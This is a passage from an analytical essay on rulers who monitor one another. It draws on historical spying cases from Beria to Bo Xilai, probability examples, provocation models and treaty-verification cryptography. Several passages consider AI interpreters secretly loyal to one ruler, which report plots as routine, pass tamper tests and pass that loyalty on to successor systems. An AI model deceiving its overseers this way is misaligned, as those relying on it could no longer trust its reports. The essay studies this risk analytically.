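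Beria's ministry also gave him a source of news that he controlled. In May he reported to the Presidium that the authorities had arrested, killed or exiled 270,000 Lithuanians, a tenth of the population, since 1944, and he recommended putting more Lithuanians in senior posts. The Presidium backed the report, and Khrushchev soon wrote a similar one about Latvia. His colleagues objected mainly to how Beria was using the police. In a letter from custody dated 1 July 1953 (published in translation by the Wilson Center), Beria accepted their criticism of him for wanting to send out his ministry's reports with the Central Committee's decisions.

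The plotters thought an open challenge would be fatal because, Khrushchev wrote, Beria could order his guards to arrest them as soon as they raised the question. So a few of them arranged for senior army officers to wait in a room next to the Presidium meeting on 26 June and come in on a signal. The army then replaced the Kremlin guards, surrounded the ministry's buildings and moved two tank divisions into the capital. Beria was held in an underground bunker, where he couldn't reach his own forces.

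Torigian found no reliable evidence that Beria was planning a coup. Molotov later called the idea "foolishness", but said that the others had believed it, had no time to establish whether Beria was guilty and couldn't take the risk. This closely resembles the reasoning of a ruler whose mistrust has passed the limit in the simple game. But surveillance wasn't the only reason they mistrusted Beria. He had also offended the older leaders, gained prestige from the atomic bomb programme and threatened to remove Bulganin, so someone with the same files but a gentler history might have survived.

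Beria's control of the police didn't protect him from the plot. An early CIA assessment considered it almost impossible to arrange his arrest in Moscow, given his intelligence sources and police power, but his letters suggest he was astonished. Few people knew the whole plan, and Khrushchev was careful about what he told the rest. When he went to sound out Kliment Voroshilov, another member of the Presidium, Voroshilov began by loudly praising Beria, so Khrushchev kept quiet. Voroshilov may have meant it, or he may have been worried about hidden microphones. Some members seem to have expected only a demotion, and several jumped from their seats when the officers came in.

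A ruler whose police were machines would be harder to isolate. Beria's men didn't rally to him, partly because the army was already holding him and they would have had to fight it to free him. Brandt could give his robots a standing order to attack if he disappeared. If Adler and Costa knew about the order, it might deter them from arresting Brandt or persuade them that they had to disable the robots first.

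### A briefcase on the way to Beijing

The best evidence of what a spy learned comes from the United States, because President Richard Nixon recorded his meetings. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, believed he was excluding them from policy on Vietnam, China and the Soviet Union. In September 1970 Charles Radford, a young navy stenographer, started work in their liaison office at the National Security Council, the staff Henry Kissinger ran for Nixon.

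Radford stole an estimated 5,000 documents in 13 months, according to Rosen's 2026 essay *The Secret History of the Deep State*. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the affair describes how he copied papers at the office, went through Kissinger's briefcase on a foreign trip and kept carbon copies that should have been destroyed. The admirals in charge of the liaison office passed the material to the Chiefs. TIME's *Sticky Fingers* reported in 1974 that Radford had sworn to a Senate committee that he was acting on orders.

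The Chiefs could therefore read about policies Nixon was hiding from most of his government. Radford accompanied Kissinger in 1971 on the Asian tour during which Kissinger pretended to fall ill in Pakistan and flew secretly to Beijing. Radford also knew about the secret talks with North Vietnam. He remembered his superiors being delighted with what he brought them. Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said the papers were useless because he already knew what was in them, but he had an obvious reason to say so.

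There is no sign that this access made the Chiefs less suspicious of Nixon, and little reason why it should have. They disliked his approach to China and the Soviet Union, and the papers confirmed that he was pursuing it. But although they learned a great deal, they apparently did very little with it. They didn't try to remove him, and he went to China as planned.

Nixon found out by accident. In December 1971 the journalist Jack Anderson published minutes of secret meetings about the war between India and Pakistan, and investigators traced the leak to the liaison office. During a lie-detector test, Radford denied leaking to Anderson, but when the examiner asked whether he had passed secrets to anyone else, he broke down and admitted what he had been doing for the admirals.

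When Nixon's aides told him on 21 December, he called it "a federal offense of the highest order" and wanted to prosecute Moorer. His attorney general, John Mitchell, warned that prosecution would turn the Joint Chiefs against him and advised him to "paper this thing over". Nixon agreed. He closed the liaison office, and Radford's immediate superior, Admiral Robert Welander, went to a remote command at sea. Radford was sent to Oregon, and his telephone was tapped. Moorer kept his job, and Nixon reappointed him a few months later, according to History News Network's *The NYT Whitewashes the Obituary for Thomas Moorer*.

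Nixon left Moorer alone partly to protect the reputation of the armed forces in wartime and partly because he feared what Radford might say in court. Nixon said in 1975 testimony, which Rosen was the first to publish, that a prosecution might have led Radford to expose stolen secrets about the exchanges with China and the negotiations over Vietnam.

Nixon also gained a hold over Moorer. According to *New Evidence Confirms Pentagon Stole and Leaked Top Secret Documents*, Nixon believed that the exposed officers would be too weak to do anything but cooperate with the White House. The historian Melvin Small has speculated that he kept Moorer on for that reason. Each side now knew something that could seriously damage the other, and neither used it. This kept the peace for a time but had little to do with trust. On the day he learned of the spying, Nixon considered tapping the telephone of Kissinger's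 deputy, General Alexander Haig, in case Haig was involved.

Everyone in the chain blamed the man below him. Welander thought Radford should go to jail, Moorer thought Welander should, and Kissinger thought Moorer should. Moorer told Mitchell he had assumed his liaison man was arranging it all with Kissinger.

Kissinger warned that so much tolerance would have very serious consequences, and Rosen thinks he was right. But Nixon lost office over the Watergate scandal, and it is hard to see how punishing Moorer would have saved him. Nixon could be tolerant mainly because he didn't expect Moorer to arrest him. The affair reminded the Pentagon's lead investigator of *Seven Days in May*, a novel about an attempted military coup, but the president and his aides discussed how to avoid embarrassment, not how to survive a coup. Khrushchev and Malenkov had no constitution they could rely on, and co-rulers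 wouldn't either.

### The telephone in Chongqing

In August 2011 China's leader, Hu Jintao, spoke on a secure line to Ma Wen, the minister of supervision, who was visiting Chongqing. Special devices detected that someone was listening. Ansfield and Johnson (2012), in *Ousted Chinese Leader Is Said to Have Spied on Other Top Officials*, report that the listeners worked for Bo Xilai, the city's party chief, who hoped to join the top leadership the following year.

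Bo and his police chief, Wang Lijun, had spent several years building a system to monitor telephones and the internet, officially to fight crime and keep order. They also used it on politicians. One analyst, citing a colonel, said Bo tried to tap nearly every senior leader who visited the city because he wanted to know exactly what they thought of him. The targets included Zhou Yongkang, the head of the country's security services, who reportedly supported Bo.

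Bo probably learned little from Hu's call. Nobody has revealed what it was about, but Chinese leaders considered most telephones so unsafe that they usually shared important information in person or in writing. But party insiders told Ansfield and Johnson that the discovery of the tapping showed how far Bo would go to gain power, and deepened doubts about whether the party could trust him with a top position.

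The discovery led indirectly to Bo's fall. Investigators from Beijing focused on Wang, who stood to take the blame. Wang filed two complaints with the party's discipline commission, accusing Bo of ordering the taps on central leaders. Meanwhile, Bo found out that Wang had also been tapping him and his wife. In February 2012, after losing his post, Wang fled to an American consulate, where he spoke mostly about the death of a British businessman, Neil Heywood. The authorities accused Bo's wife of arranging Heywood's murder, and Bo lost his positions.

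That murder accusation would probably have been enough to ruin Bo, so we can't tell how much the wiretapping mattered. The wiretapping story also relies on nearly a dozen people with party connections who would not be named, and the party left it out of its public account. One official explained that the murder and the money were enough to settle the matter in public. But an internal preliminary indictment from March 2012 reportedly accused Bo of damaging party unity by collecting evidence on other leaders.

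Bo may have recorded Hu by accident, since he had ordered his men to monitor Ma's line and Hu was the person she spoke to. A system that covers a whole city will eventually record a colleague its owner never meant to target, and the colleague may not believe it was an accident. An AI system that covered everything would record colleagues this way every day.

### The people who run the equipment

Wang Lijun built a surveillance system for Bo and then used it on him. Leaders in Beijing have had similar worries about the General Office, the party department that handles their documents, bodyguards and secure telephones. *The authority, functions and political intrigues of the General Office* describes the rules for the telephone operators, who live at the exchange, go home once a month and may not listen to the calls. These rules suggest that the leaders know how much the operators could learn.

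Yang Shangkun ran the General Office from 1949 to 1965. Around 1961, a member of Mao Zedong's entourage saw recording machines, tapes and wires that security men had just removed from Mao's private train. They had found more in the guesthouse where Mao was staying. Mao had the equipment photographed as evidence. Yang later lost his post, was sent to a provincial job and was purged at the start of the Cultural Revolution. This sequence suggests, but does not prove, that the bugging caused his downfall.

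But Yang stayed in charge of the office for about four more years. Mao seems to have been wary of him anyway, because he had studied in Russia and belonged to a group that wanted to follow the Soviet example. A CIA study names Yang among several senior officials who may have resisted Mao in 1965, or at least shown too little enthusiasm. Mao turned on others in that group too, and their fall can be explained without any secret recordings. The recordings may have made Mao distrust Yang more, or just given him a useful accusation.

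One of Yang's successors, Ling Jihua, who ran the office from 2007 to 2012, was also accused of spying. He allegedly tried to tap other leaders' confidential lines, and the authorities reportedly found 2,700 of the office's confidential documents when they raided his home. These claims came out while the party was prosecuting him for corruption, so they deserve the same caution as the charges against Beria.

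Wang Gang ran the General Office just before Ling. Jiang Zemin, who gave up the party leadership in 2002, had appointed him, reportedly to watch Jiang's successor, Hu Jintao. If so, Jiang's informant spent about five years running the department that handled Hu's papers and telephones. Once Hu was strong enough, he replaced Wang with Ling, his own former secretary. Wang received a seat on the Politburo, and there was no public break. This account comes from an interview with one member of the General Office's staff, and it doesn't establish whether Hu knew that Wang was watching him.

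With AI, a ruler would need far fewer of these people. He wouldn't have to worry about a stenographer breaking down in an interview or a police chief fleeing to a foreign consulate. That would make secret spying harder to discover and remove one reason not to try it. But somebody would still control the system's permissions and updates. If Costa ran the network through which Adler and Brandt watched each other, he could read whatever both of them collected. They might then see him as a threat, much as Malenkov and Khrushchev saw Beria.

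### What the discovery tells the target

The four best-known or least dramatic of these cases differ in almost every respect:

| Who watched whom | Did the target know? | What the watcher learned | What the target did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beria and the Presidium, 1953 | They suspected it, perhaps wrongly | Nothing that saved him | Arrested and executed him |
| The Joint Chiefs and Nixon, 1970–71 | Only after an unrelated leak | Secret policy on China and Vietnam | Closed the office but kept Moorer |
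| Bo and Hu, 2011 | Yes, from detection devices | Probably very little | Sent investigators after Bo's police chief |
| Jiang's man and Hu, 2002–07 (reported) | Unknown | Unknown | Replaced him after five years |

The outcomes seem to have depended more on whether the target could safely punish the watcher, and whether he could safely wait, than on how much the watcher learned. Hu could punish Bo without much danger to himself. Nixon thought punishing Moorer would do more harm than tolerating him. Beria's colleagues thought waiting might get them killed. The amount of information doesn't explain these outcomes, since the Chiefs learned the most and suffered the least, while Beria may not have been listening at all.

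No watcher in these cases found a weakness and used it to attack, which is the danger that Coe and Vaynman's model describes. No watcher is recorded as having come to trust his target, either. The clearest reactions came from people who were watched or believed they were. Most theory about monitoring concerns what the watcher learns from his target, so it leaves out much of what happened in these cases.

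If a ruler finds that a colleague has tapped his telephone, how much more he should suspect that colleague depends on how many peaceful rulers would have done the same, as with a contingency plan. Suppose Brandt thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that Adler is an aggressor, and then finds Adler's tap. If he believes that half of all aggressors but only a tenth of peaceful rulers would plant one, that chance rises to 56 per cent. If he thinks 40 per cent of peaceful rulers would do it too, it rises only to 24 per cent.

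That may help explain why the Chongqing taps caused such alarm. An official told Ansfield and Johnson that everyone in China was improving their surveillance, but not everyone dared to use it on the central leaders. Haig was much more relaxed about spying at the Pentagon, where he said the army, navy and air force routinely spied on one another. He was defending himself against suspicion that he had helped Radford, so he had reason to make such spying sound normal.

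If Adler and Brandt had both agreed to the taps, Brandt would learn nothing about Adler by finding one. The historical cases probably overstate how much anger an open arrangement would cause, because the offence in them came from secrecy and from breaking a rule. But openness doesn't remove the fear of what a rival could do with the information. Beria's colleagues were afraid because they knew his ministry could listen to them. Consenting to it wouldn't have helped them unless they could also listen to Beria, or at least be sure that he couldn't use what he heard.

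### Listening less

After removing Beria, the Soviet leaders limited the power of the political police, which seems to have calmed them. They stopped the eavesdropping on three marshals, destroyed the compromising material on one of them, Georgii Zhukov, and cut 8,704 people from the ministry's staff. An army general became one of its deputy ministers. In 1954 they moved the political police into a Committee of State Security, the KGB, which they intended to keep under closer party control.

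These were joint measures against a danger they all faced, and some of the measures could be checked. A marshal, for example, could see that an army man was now at the top of the police ministry. Losing a power struggle also became less deadly. Molotov, Malenkov and Kaganovich later lost their places in the leadership, but Molotov and Kaganovich lived long enough to give interviewers their own accounts of Beria's arrest.

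The limits on the police probably don't explain all of this. The survivors had spent years in fear of Stalin and had good reasons not to start killing one another again. The party also returned to regular meetings, which Boix and Svolik consider important. And the limits didn't last, since the KGB played a decisive part in removing Khrushchev in 1964. Still, of these cases, this one came closest to a steadier joint leadership. The rulers achieved it by reducing surveillance of one another and placing the police under common control, and none of them proposed that they all monitor one another.

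Co-rulers with AI might find that example hard to follow. The Soviet leaders could dismiss thousands of policemen and see that they had gone. If Brandt promised to stop monitoring Adler with AI, Adler would have no similar way to check, and Brandt could switch the system back on in a moment.

### The cases that nobody recorded

Historians are much more likely to hear about spying that ends in an arrest. Suppose rulers secretly watched their colleagues in 100 cases, of which 20 ended in a purge or a coup and 80 came to nothing. If historians learn of 90 per cent of the first group and 5 per cent of the second, they will know of 18 cases that ended badly and four that came to nothing. More than four fifths of the cases they know of will have ended badly, compared with one fifth of all cases.

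The Radford affair nearly stayed hidden. Nixon and his aides covered it up, and reporters broke the story in 1974, after the Watergate investigations had begun to expose the administration's other secrets. If Nixon had finished his term without scandal, the clearest example of a leader tolerating a spy might still be unknown. A ruler who eavesdropped on a colleague for years and was reassured to hear nothing alarming would have even less reason to tell anyone.

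The record can also err in the other direction, because a ruler who used secret recordings to destroy a colleague would probably keep the recordings and announce some other charge. The winners decide which accusations to make. Beria's colleagues told the Central Committee that he had spied on them when it helped to justify his arrest. Bo's opponents kept the wiretapping out of their public case because they thought revealing it would do too much damage. The presence or absence of an official accusation is therefore only weak evidence of whether spying happened.

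Almost all of this spying was secret and one-way. Even countermeasures, such as the tap on Radford and Wang Lijun's surveillance of Bo, were secret. None of these leaders agreed to be watched by his colleagues in return for watching them, and nobody had access to nearly all of a colleague's conversations and orders. The cases are good evidence about what happens when a ruler discovers a spy or fears the man who runs the police, but weak evidence about three rulers who have each consented to near-total monitoring and can all see the same material.

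## How could one ruler deceive another through monitoring data?

If Brandt agrees to let Adler watch him, he will know roughly what Adler is looking at and can try to change it. He could hide a plot by keeping evidence of it out of the material he hands over. He could frame Costa by planting false evidence of a plot, and Costa could do the same to him. He could produce so much ambiguous material that Adler can't pick out what matters. He could also corrupt the AI system that Adler uses to interpret the data.

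These tricks can do damage even if nobody tries them, because once Adler thinks Brandt or Costa could deceive him, he has to trust both good and bad news less.

### What an all-clear is worth

Suppose Adler thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that Brandt is plotting against him. Adler's monitor catches 95 per cent of plots and never gives a false alarm, and this month it detects nothing. The probability that Brandt is plotting and the monitor missed it is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, and the probability that he is innocent is 0.8. The chance that he is plotting has therefore fallen to 0.01/0.81, or about 1 per cent.

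Now suppose that a plotter would control the feed half the time and use it to send Adler an all-clear. The monitor would then miss the half of plots in which the plotter controls the feed and 5 per cent of the rest, or 52.5 per cent in all. After an all-clear, the chance that Brandt is plotting would be 0.105/0.905, or about 12 per cent.

Adler might respond by buying a better monitor, but this would hardly help:

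| Chance that a plotter controls the feed | Suspicion after an all-clear, if the monitor catches 95% of the plots it can see | Suspicion if it catches all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% | 0% |
| 10% | 3.5% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 11.6% | 11.1% |
| 90% | 18.5% | 18.4% |

Waiting doesn't help much either. If the feed is genuine and the monitor's mistakes are unrelated from month to month, a few all-clears in a row would remove nearly all of Adler's suspicion. But if Brandt controls the feed in January, he probably still controls it in December, and Adler would get the same false report every month. That possibility would keep Adler's suspicion at about 11 per cent even after a year of all-clears.

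A second source would reassure Adler more. If he also watches Brandt's depots by satellite, and a plotter would have an independent 50 per cent chance of controlling each source, an all-clear from both reduces his suspicion to about 6 per cent. If one break-in gave Brandt control of both, the second source would add almost nothing.

An all-clear can keep the peace even if the ruler who receives it has doubts about it. When the first-strike advantage was 0.8 in the simple game, Adler would attack if he thought there was more than a one in six chance that Brandt was an aggressor. If he treats a plotter as an aggressor, his initial estimate of 20 per cent would lead him to attack, but the 12 per cent he reaches after an all-clear would not. The all-clear would keep him from attacking unless he thought a plotter would control the feed more than about 79 per cent of the time.

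Adler may also discover that Brandt has doctored the feed. This wouldn't prove that Brandt is plotting, because a peaceful ruler could have other reasons to doctor it, such as hiding that most of his robots don't work. If half of plotters and 30 per cent of peaceful rulers would doctor their data, the discovery raises Adler's suspicion from 20 per cent to only 29 per cent.

### When the head of security joins the plot

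In 1964 Nikita Khrushchev could expect the KGB to warn him of a conspiracy, but its chairman, Vladimir Semichastny, had joined a plot against him. The plotters spent a long time recruiting supporters among regional party officials, and anyone they approached could have reported them. Khrushchev still received no warning from the KGB, just as he would have received none if there had been no plot.

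A warning reached Nikita Khrushchev by another route. In *My Father Nikita Khrushchev's Downfall*, Sergei Khrushchev describes a phone call from a man who wanted to tell Nikita about the plot in person. Sergei suggested that he call Semichastny, since the KGB would take care of everything. The man said he couldn't, because Semichastny was an active participant. He added that he was alone with a special telephone by chance and might not be able to call again.

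According to Time, the caller was a former KGB guard, and Nikita Khrushchev at first dismissed the story as nonsense. He realised too late that his son was right. *Khrushchev in retirement* (2020), on Marjorie Farquharson's blog, carries the historian Roy Medvedev's account of 12 October, the day the Presidium met to remove Khrushchev. In that account, all but one of the telephones at his residence stopped working, and he was too excited about other things to notice.

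The story of the call comes from Khrushchev's devoted son, writing long afterwards, so we shouldn't rely on every word of it. But Semichastny's part in the plot is well established, and it explains why the warning was so hard to act on. Khrushchev would normally have checked it with the KGB, and Semichastny, who ran the KGB, could have told him it was false.

Adler would have the same problem if the AI system that interpreted Brandt's messages was secretly loyal to Brandt. Every message could be genuine and complete and pass any test for tampering, but the system would describe preparations for a coup as routine police work. If Adler tested it with an invented plot, it might report that plot and still conceal the real one.

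Forethought also warns that secretly loyal AI systems could build the same loyalty into the systems that replace them, so an entire AI workforce could descend from a few compromised systems. If all three rulers' interpreters descended from one that Costa's staff had corrupted, Adler and Brandt could compare results every morning, find that they agreed, and both miss Costa's plot.

By some accounts, Semichastny refused to let the other plotters kill Khrushchev. A human accomplice may refuse to go further even after he has agreed to deceive his leader, but someone who corrupts an AI interpreter can presumably leave it without any such limit.

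### Burying a plot in genuine messages

Brandt could hide a plot in the record by surrounding it with other activity that looks just as suspicious. Volume alone is no longer enough to hide it, but Adler's system still has to interpret each message.

In the earlier example of a million messages, Adler ran two tests whose mistakes were unrelated and ended up with eight true alarms and one false one. Suppose Brandt has his staff write 200 innocent messages that both tests are likely to flag, perhaps for an exercise in which the police surround Adler's house. If all 200 reach Adler's list, fewer than one in 25 of his alarms will be true. Adler can't accuse Brandt of forgery, since Brandt's staff really wrote the messages and the exercise really took place.

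Brandt could also repeat the exercise every week. Adler would be frightened at first but would lose interest after enough repetitions, and Brandt could then use another exercise as cover for a real attack. Familiarity with such exercises seems to have kept the Warsaw Pact calm in 1983, but it is less reassuring if the ruler who holds them knows that his rival relies on it.

Flooding is risky for Brandt too, because Adler might attack over one of the decoys. Flooding makes more sense for a plotter who is nearly ready, or who is sure Adler will want to check before acting. A peaceful Brandt has good reason to keep his messages short, dull and easy to understand.

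### The case against Röhm

Ernst Röhm led the SA, the Nazi party's paramilitary force. By June 1934 the SA had nearly three million men, while the Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000. The SA's leaders wanted to replace the professional army with a "People's Army". According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Röhm Purge*, Heinrich Himmler and Reinhard Heydrich of the SS began conspiring with Hermann Göring in April to persuade Hitler to eliminate Röhm. They then planted rumours and evidence that Röhm was planning a coup.

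According to the World History Encyclopedia, one of the stories was that France had paid Röhm 12 million marks to overthrow the regime. New Histories' *Ernst Röhm* (2009) says surviving records suggest that Himmler and Heydrich fabricated the accusation. The accusation was easy to believe because Röhm boasted about the SA's strength and his men had well-known grievances.

On 30 June the SS began arresting and shooting SA leaders, and Röhm died the next day. *The Purge of the SA Reconsidered* (2011) recounts the regime's claim that they had been plotting with the former chancellor Kurt von Schleicher and a foreign power. The purge killed about ninety people, including Schleicher. The museum says that neither Röhm nor his top commanders ever planned to seize power.

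It also says that Hitler was well aware of this. If so, the forgery probably didn't deceive the man it was nominally meant for. Hitler hesitated for months and acted mainly to keep the support of the army, whose leaders were threatening to overthrow his government if he didn't control the SA. But other people had to go along with the purge. The plotters showed false evidence to senior SS officers six days beforehand, and the story of a coup later gave the public a reason for the killings. Within three weeks, Hitler rewarded Himmler by making the SS independent of the SA.

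A ruler can therefore use forged evidence without believing it. Adler's drones would attack Brandt on his order, so he wouldn't need a dossier for that, but he might need one to persuade Costa to stand aside. If Costa later received evidence that Brandt had been plotting, Costa would have to ask whether Adler had been deceived or was trying to deceive him.

### A true warning that nobody believes

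In the example so far, Adler's monitor never gives a false warning, so a warning would prove that Brandt was plotting. Suppose Costa can now plant false evidence, and would do so in 20 per cent of cases where Brandt is innocent. The probability of a true warning is 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19, and the probability of a false one is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. After a warning, the chance that Brandt is plotting is therefore 0.19/0.35, or 54 per cent.

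If Adler thinks Costa would frame an innocent Brandt half the time, an alarm means there is only a 32 per cent chance that Brandt is plotting. That is just below the limit of one third in the first version of the game, so Adler does nothing, although the monitor is excellent at detecting real plots. Adler's belief about Costa is enough to cause this, even if Costa has never forged anything.

If Brandt is guilty and Adler confronts him with a recording, he can say that Costa forged it. The denial proves nothing, but it reminds Adler that the recording could be fake. Brandt might prepare for this by planting a clumsy forgery against himself and letting Adler expose it. Adler would then be more likely to dismiss a real recording later.

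Hiding and framing together leave Adler with very little useful information from the monitor. If a plotter would control the feed half the time and Costa would frame an innocent Brandt 20 per cent of the time, a warning raises Adler's suspicion from 20 to 37 per cent and an all-clear lowers it to 14 per cent. With an honest feed and no framing, a warning from the same monitor would have raised it to 100 per cent and an all-clear would have lowered it to 1 per cent.

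### The dossier on Tukhachevsky

In 1937 Stalin had Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky and other senior Red Army officers executed for treason. According to a well-known story, Reinhard Heydrich's Nazi intelligence service had forged papers that made Tukhachevsky look like a German agent, which foreign intermediaries then passed to Moscow.

Spartacus Educational's *Mikhail Tukhachevsky* quotes a detailed account of the forged dossier. It had 32 pages and came with a photograph of Leon Trotsky, Stalin's exiled rival, with German officials. The forgers took Tukhachevsky's signature from a 1926 agreement on technical help for the Soviet air force, imitated his style in a letter, and copied German generals' signatures from bank cheques. Medvedev was convinced that Heydrich arranged the forgery, but warned against giving the false accusations too much weight.

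Military History Now's *The Great Terror* (2015) goes further and says the whole story is very likely a myth. Several memoirs that once supported it have turned out to be inaccurate, and nothing in the Russian archives, which partially opened in the early 1990s, confirms it. Stalin didn't mention a dossier at the key meetings in 1937 and 1938 where he told the wider army about the alleged plot.

This last point is strong, because Stalin was trying to convince the officers and would have had good reason to mention the dossier if he had it. Still, papers may be missing from the archives, and he might have kept the dossier to himself. Even if Heydrich did forge it, it probably changed little. The prosecutors relied on confessions that interrogators had forced out of the accused, so Stalin had little need for forged evidence.

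The case is therefore poor evidence that a forged file can bring down a commander, although people often tell it that way. It better illustrates how hard such a question is to settle. Historians still disagree about whether the dossier existed after more than eighty years, and Adler might have only one evening to decide about a file on Brandt.

### Forgeries that pass the test

The forgers in the story had to look for one real signature, but monitoring would give Costa years of Brandt's letters, telephone calls and camera footage. An AI system could learn from these to imitate Brandt's style, voice and face. More complete monitoring would let the rulers make better forgeries of one another.

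Adler could test a recording with software that looks for signs of fabrication. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of forgeries and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of genuine recordings (both rates are invented). With the earlier figures, a recording of Brandt planning a coup has a 54 per cent chance of being genuine before the test. If it passes, the chance rises to 92 per cent, and if it fails, the chance falls to 6 per cent.

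But Costa may own the same detector. He could forge fifty versions of the recording and send Adler one that passes. The test would then catch none of his forgeries, and after a pass the chance that the recording is genuine would be 53 per cent, about what it was before the test. A recording that failed would be more believable than one that passed, since Costa would never have sent a forgery that failed.

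Adler could therefore learn little about a detector's value against Costa from its score on a public collection of fakes. He would need its success rate against forgeries made to defeat it, and Costa has no reason to let anyone measure that. Adler could keep his detector secret, but then he couldn't easily use it to convince Brandt that a recording was false.

Written orders are probably the hardest to authenticate from their contents. A forger can get the shadows wrong in a video or the breathing wrong in a voice recording, but a typed order to occupy a depot may be ten words long and look the same whoever typed it. Adler would have to rely on where the file came from, which cryptographic signatures can help establish.

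### How a third ruler can start a fight

Costa could also set Adler and Brandt against each other without forging anything. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012) models two decision-makers who must choose simultaneously between a hostile and a peaceful act. Neither knows how much the other would lose by being hostile. A third party, called a provocateur, wants one of them to be hostile and knows that person's true preferences. He can only send a message that everyone sees.

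Suppose Costa wants Adler to attack Brandt, and both Adler and Brandt know this. Costa's provocation still works because he sends it only when it will help him, so it reveals something about Adler. If Adler would attack anyway, or would never attack, a provocation would only make Brandt more hostile, and Costa would rather have Brandt peaceful. Costa therefore provokes only when Adler is a moderate who would stay peaceful if left alone but attack if frightened. Brandt sees the provocation, realises that Adler is about to become frightened, and gets ready to fight. Adler expects this and attacks.

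Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose each man suffers a penalty for being hostile, which is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 10, and each knows only his own. Being hostile to a peaceful colleague gains him 2 before the penalty, and being peaceful towards a hostile one loses him 6. If p is the chance that the other man is hostile, each will be hostile when his own penalty is at most 2 + 4p. Costa, who can read Adler's messages, knows Adler's penalty and provokes only when it is between about 3.4 and 4.4, which happens 10 per cent of the time.

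| | Adler is hostile | Brandt is hostile | Both are peaceful |
|---|---|---|---|
| No provocateur | 33% | 33% | 44% |
| Costa provokes | 100% | 60% | 0% |
| Costa could provoke but stays silent | 38% | 35% | 40% |

Costa does harm even when he stays silent, because Brandt can then infer that Adler isn't one of the moderates who can be frightened into attacking. Those moderates would have been peaceful if left alone, so ruling them out makes Brandt a little more nervous. Overall, Costa's presence lowers the chance of peace from 44 to 36 per cent. Baliga and Sjöström prove that Adler and Brandt would both be better off without him, however hostile they are.

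Baliga and Sjöström also explain why the two men can't just agree to ignore him. Each would like the other to be peaceful whatever he plans to do himself, so an appeal for calm doesn't prove that the man making it is peaceful. A leader who fails to react may also look weak, and they think this contributed to Jimmy Carter's defeat in the 1980 American presidential election, during the Iranian hostage crisis.

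One of Baliga and Sjöström's examples is the December 2001 attack on the Indian parliament by militants who, they say, were sponsored by Pakistan's intelligence agency. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, had sent troops to the Afghan border and was trying to suppress militant groups at home. After the attack, India mobilised for war and Musharraf moved his troops to the Indian border, which relieved the pressure on the militants. The example fits the model but doesn't test it, and it depends on their interpretation of the attackers' motives.

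Real provocateurs also use violence, and they may hide who they are. Costa could break into Brandt's network from machines that appear to belong to Adler. Brandt might then blame Adler for a real attack.

Provocation works only if each ruler becomes more inclined to fight when he expects the other to fight. In the model, a provocateur can't influence rulers who would rather back down in that situation because fighting each other is the worst outcome for both. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2016) finds that rulers tend to back down if conflict is very damaging or moving first brings little advantage. AI-controlled forces that could disable a colleague's whole force in an evening would give a large advantage to whoever moved first, so Adler and Brandt would probably be easy to provoke.

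Costa also needs to know Adler well. In the first model, a provocateur who doesn't know how Adler will react may see Adler stay peaceful and Brandt turn hostile, the reverse of what he wanted. This is less likely when tension is already high. Before AI, Costa might have had to guess Adler's mood from a few meetings and gossip. If all three rulers can read one another's messages, he can wait until Adler is frightened enough to attack but hasn't yet decided to.

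## Can a record that no ruler controls solve the problem?

Brandt can doctor the data from his own headquarters, and Costa can tamper with the networks that carry it. The three rulers might therefore try to build a record that none of them could alter alone. If all three saw the same record, including one another's alarms, peaceful rulers could also recover more easily from a false alarm. Engineers have worked on a smaller version of this problem since about 1970, for treaties that restrict nuclear tests.

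Small underground tests are hard to detect from far away, so the seismometers have to stand in the country that might cheat, the host, and send their data to another country, the monitor. The monitor worries that the host will replace the record of an explosion with one that shows no explosion. The host worries that the seismometers will send the monitor more than seismic data. They have no third party they both trust. Adler and Brandt would be in the same position if Adler put a camera in Brandt's depot.

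### A seismometer in foreign ground

The device itself is fairly easy to protect. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, describes a design in which the seismometers sit in a steel tube at the bottom of a drill hole filled with concrete. Any attempt to dig them out would shake them, and their readings would show it. The data is more vulnerable once it leaves the hole.

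Gustavus Simmons spent years on this problem at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Simmons (1985) explains in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* that a receiver can recognise a genuine message only if it contains something he already expects. Suppose each reading is a string of 48 bits (ones and zeros), and the device adds 16 zeros to the end before encrypting the result with a secret key. The monitor decrypts it and checks for the zeros. A forger without the key can only guess, and each guess has a 1 in 65,536 chance of decrypting to a string that ends in 16 zeros.

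But the host can't read what is leaving his country. In an ordinary cipher the same key encrypts and decrypts, so if the monitor gives him the key to read the messages, he can also forge them. The monitor has the key too and could forge a report of a nuclear test, and no outsider could tell which of them had written it. The monitor could hand over each key just after the device had used it, but then the host could read a message only after it had been sent.

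Ciphers with two keys largely solve this. The device encrypts each message with a secret key, and everyone else gets a second key that can only decrypt. The host can read each message before passing it on, but he can't forge one that the monitor would accept. Digital signatures work on the same principle. Anyone can check a signature, but only the holder of the secret key can produce it.

If the monitor's engineers created the secret key, they could forge messages, and the host could disown a genuine message by claiming that a defector had stolen the key. According to Anderson's chapter, the device therefore had to generate its own key after both sides had sealed it, so that no person ever knew the key.

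The builder might also have hidden something in the device. Under several proposals, one side would build identical devices and let the other take some apart. Suppose Costa's engineers make twenty cameras and doctor one. If Adler picks one at random to install and dismantles the other nineteen, the doctored camera has a 1 in 20 chance of ending up in Brandt's depot. This check works only if Adler can recognise a doctored camera from its parts. That is a reasonable hope for a camera, but much less so for an AI system that may have a secret loyalty.

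Simmons extended the idea to several parties in 1988, in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*. He linked separate authentication channels so that participants had to trust only the parts they had contributed themselves. Roughly, Adler, Brandt and Costa would each build one module, and every report from the depot would have to pass through all three. Nobody could forge a report without detection unless all three worked together. No data had to be kept secret from any of them, and they could also convince an outsider that it was genuine. David Chaum's dissertation, *Computer Systems Established, Maintained and Trusted*, describes a similar idea for whole computers, in which mutually suspicious groups each supply part of a protected "vault".

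After nearly two decades of work, Simmons claimed this was a complete technical solution. But he assumed that a suitable sensor already existed, and that the parties could cheat only by manipulating its data. His solution wouldn't stop Brandt from parking his robots where the camera can't see them.

### Ten hidden bits

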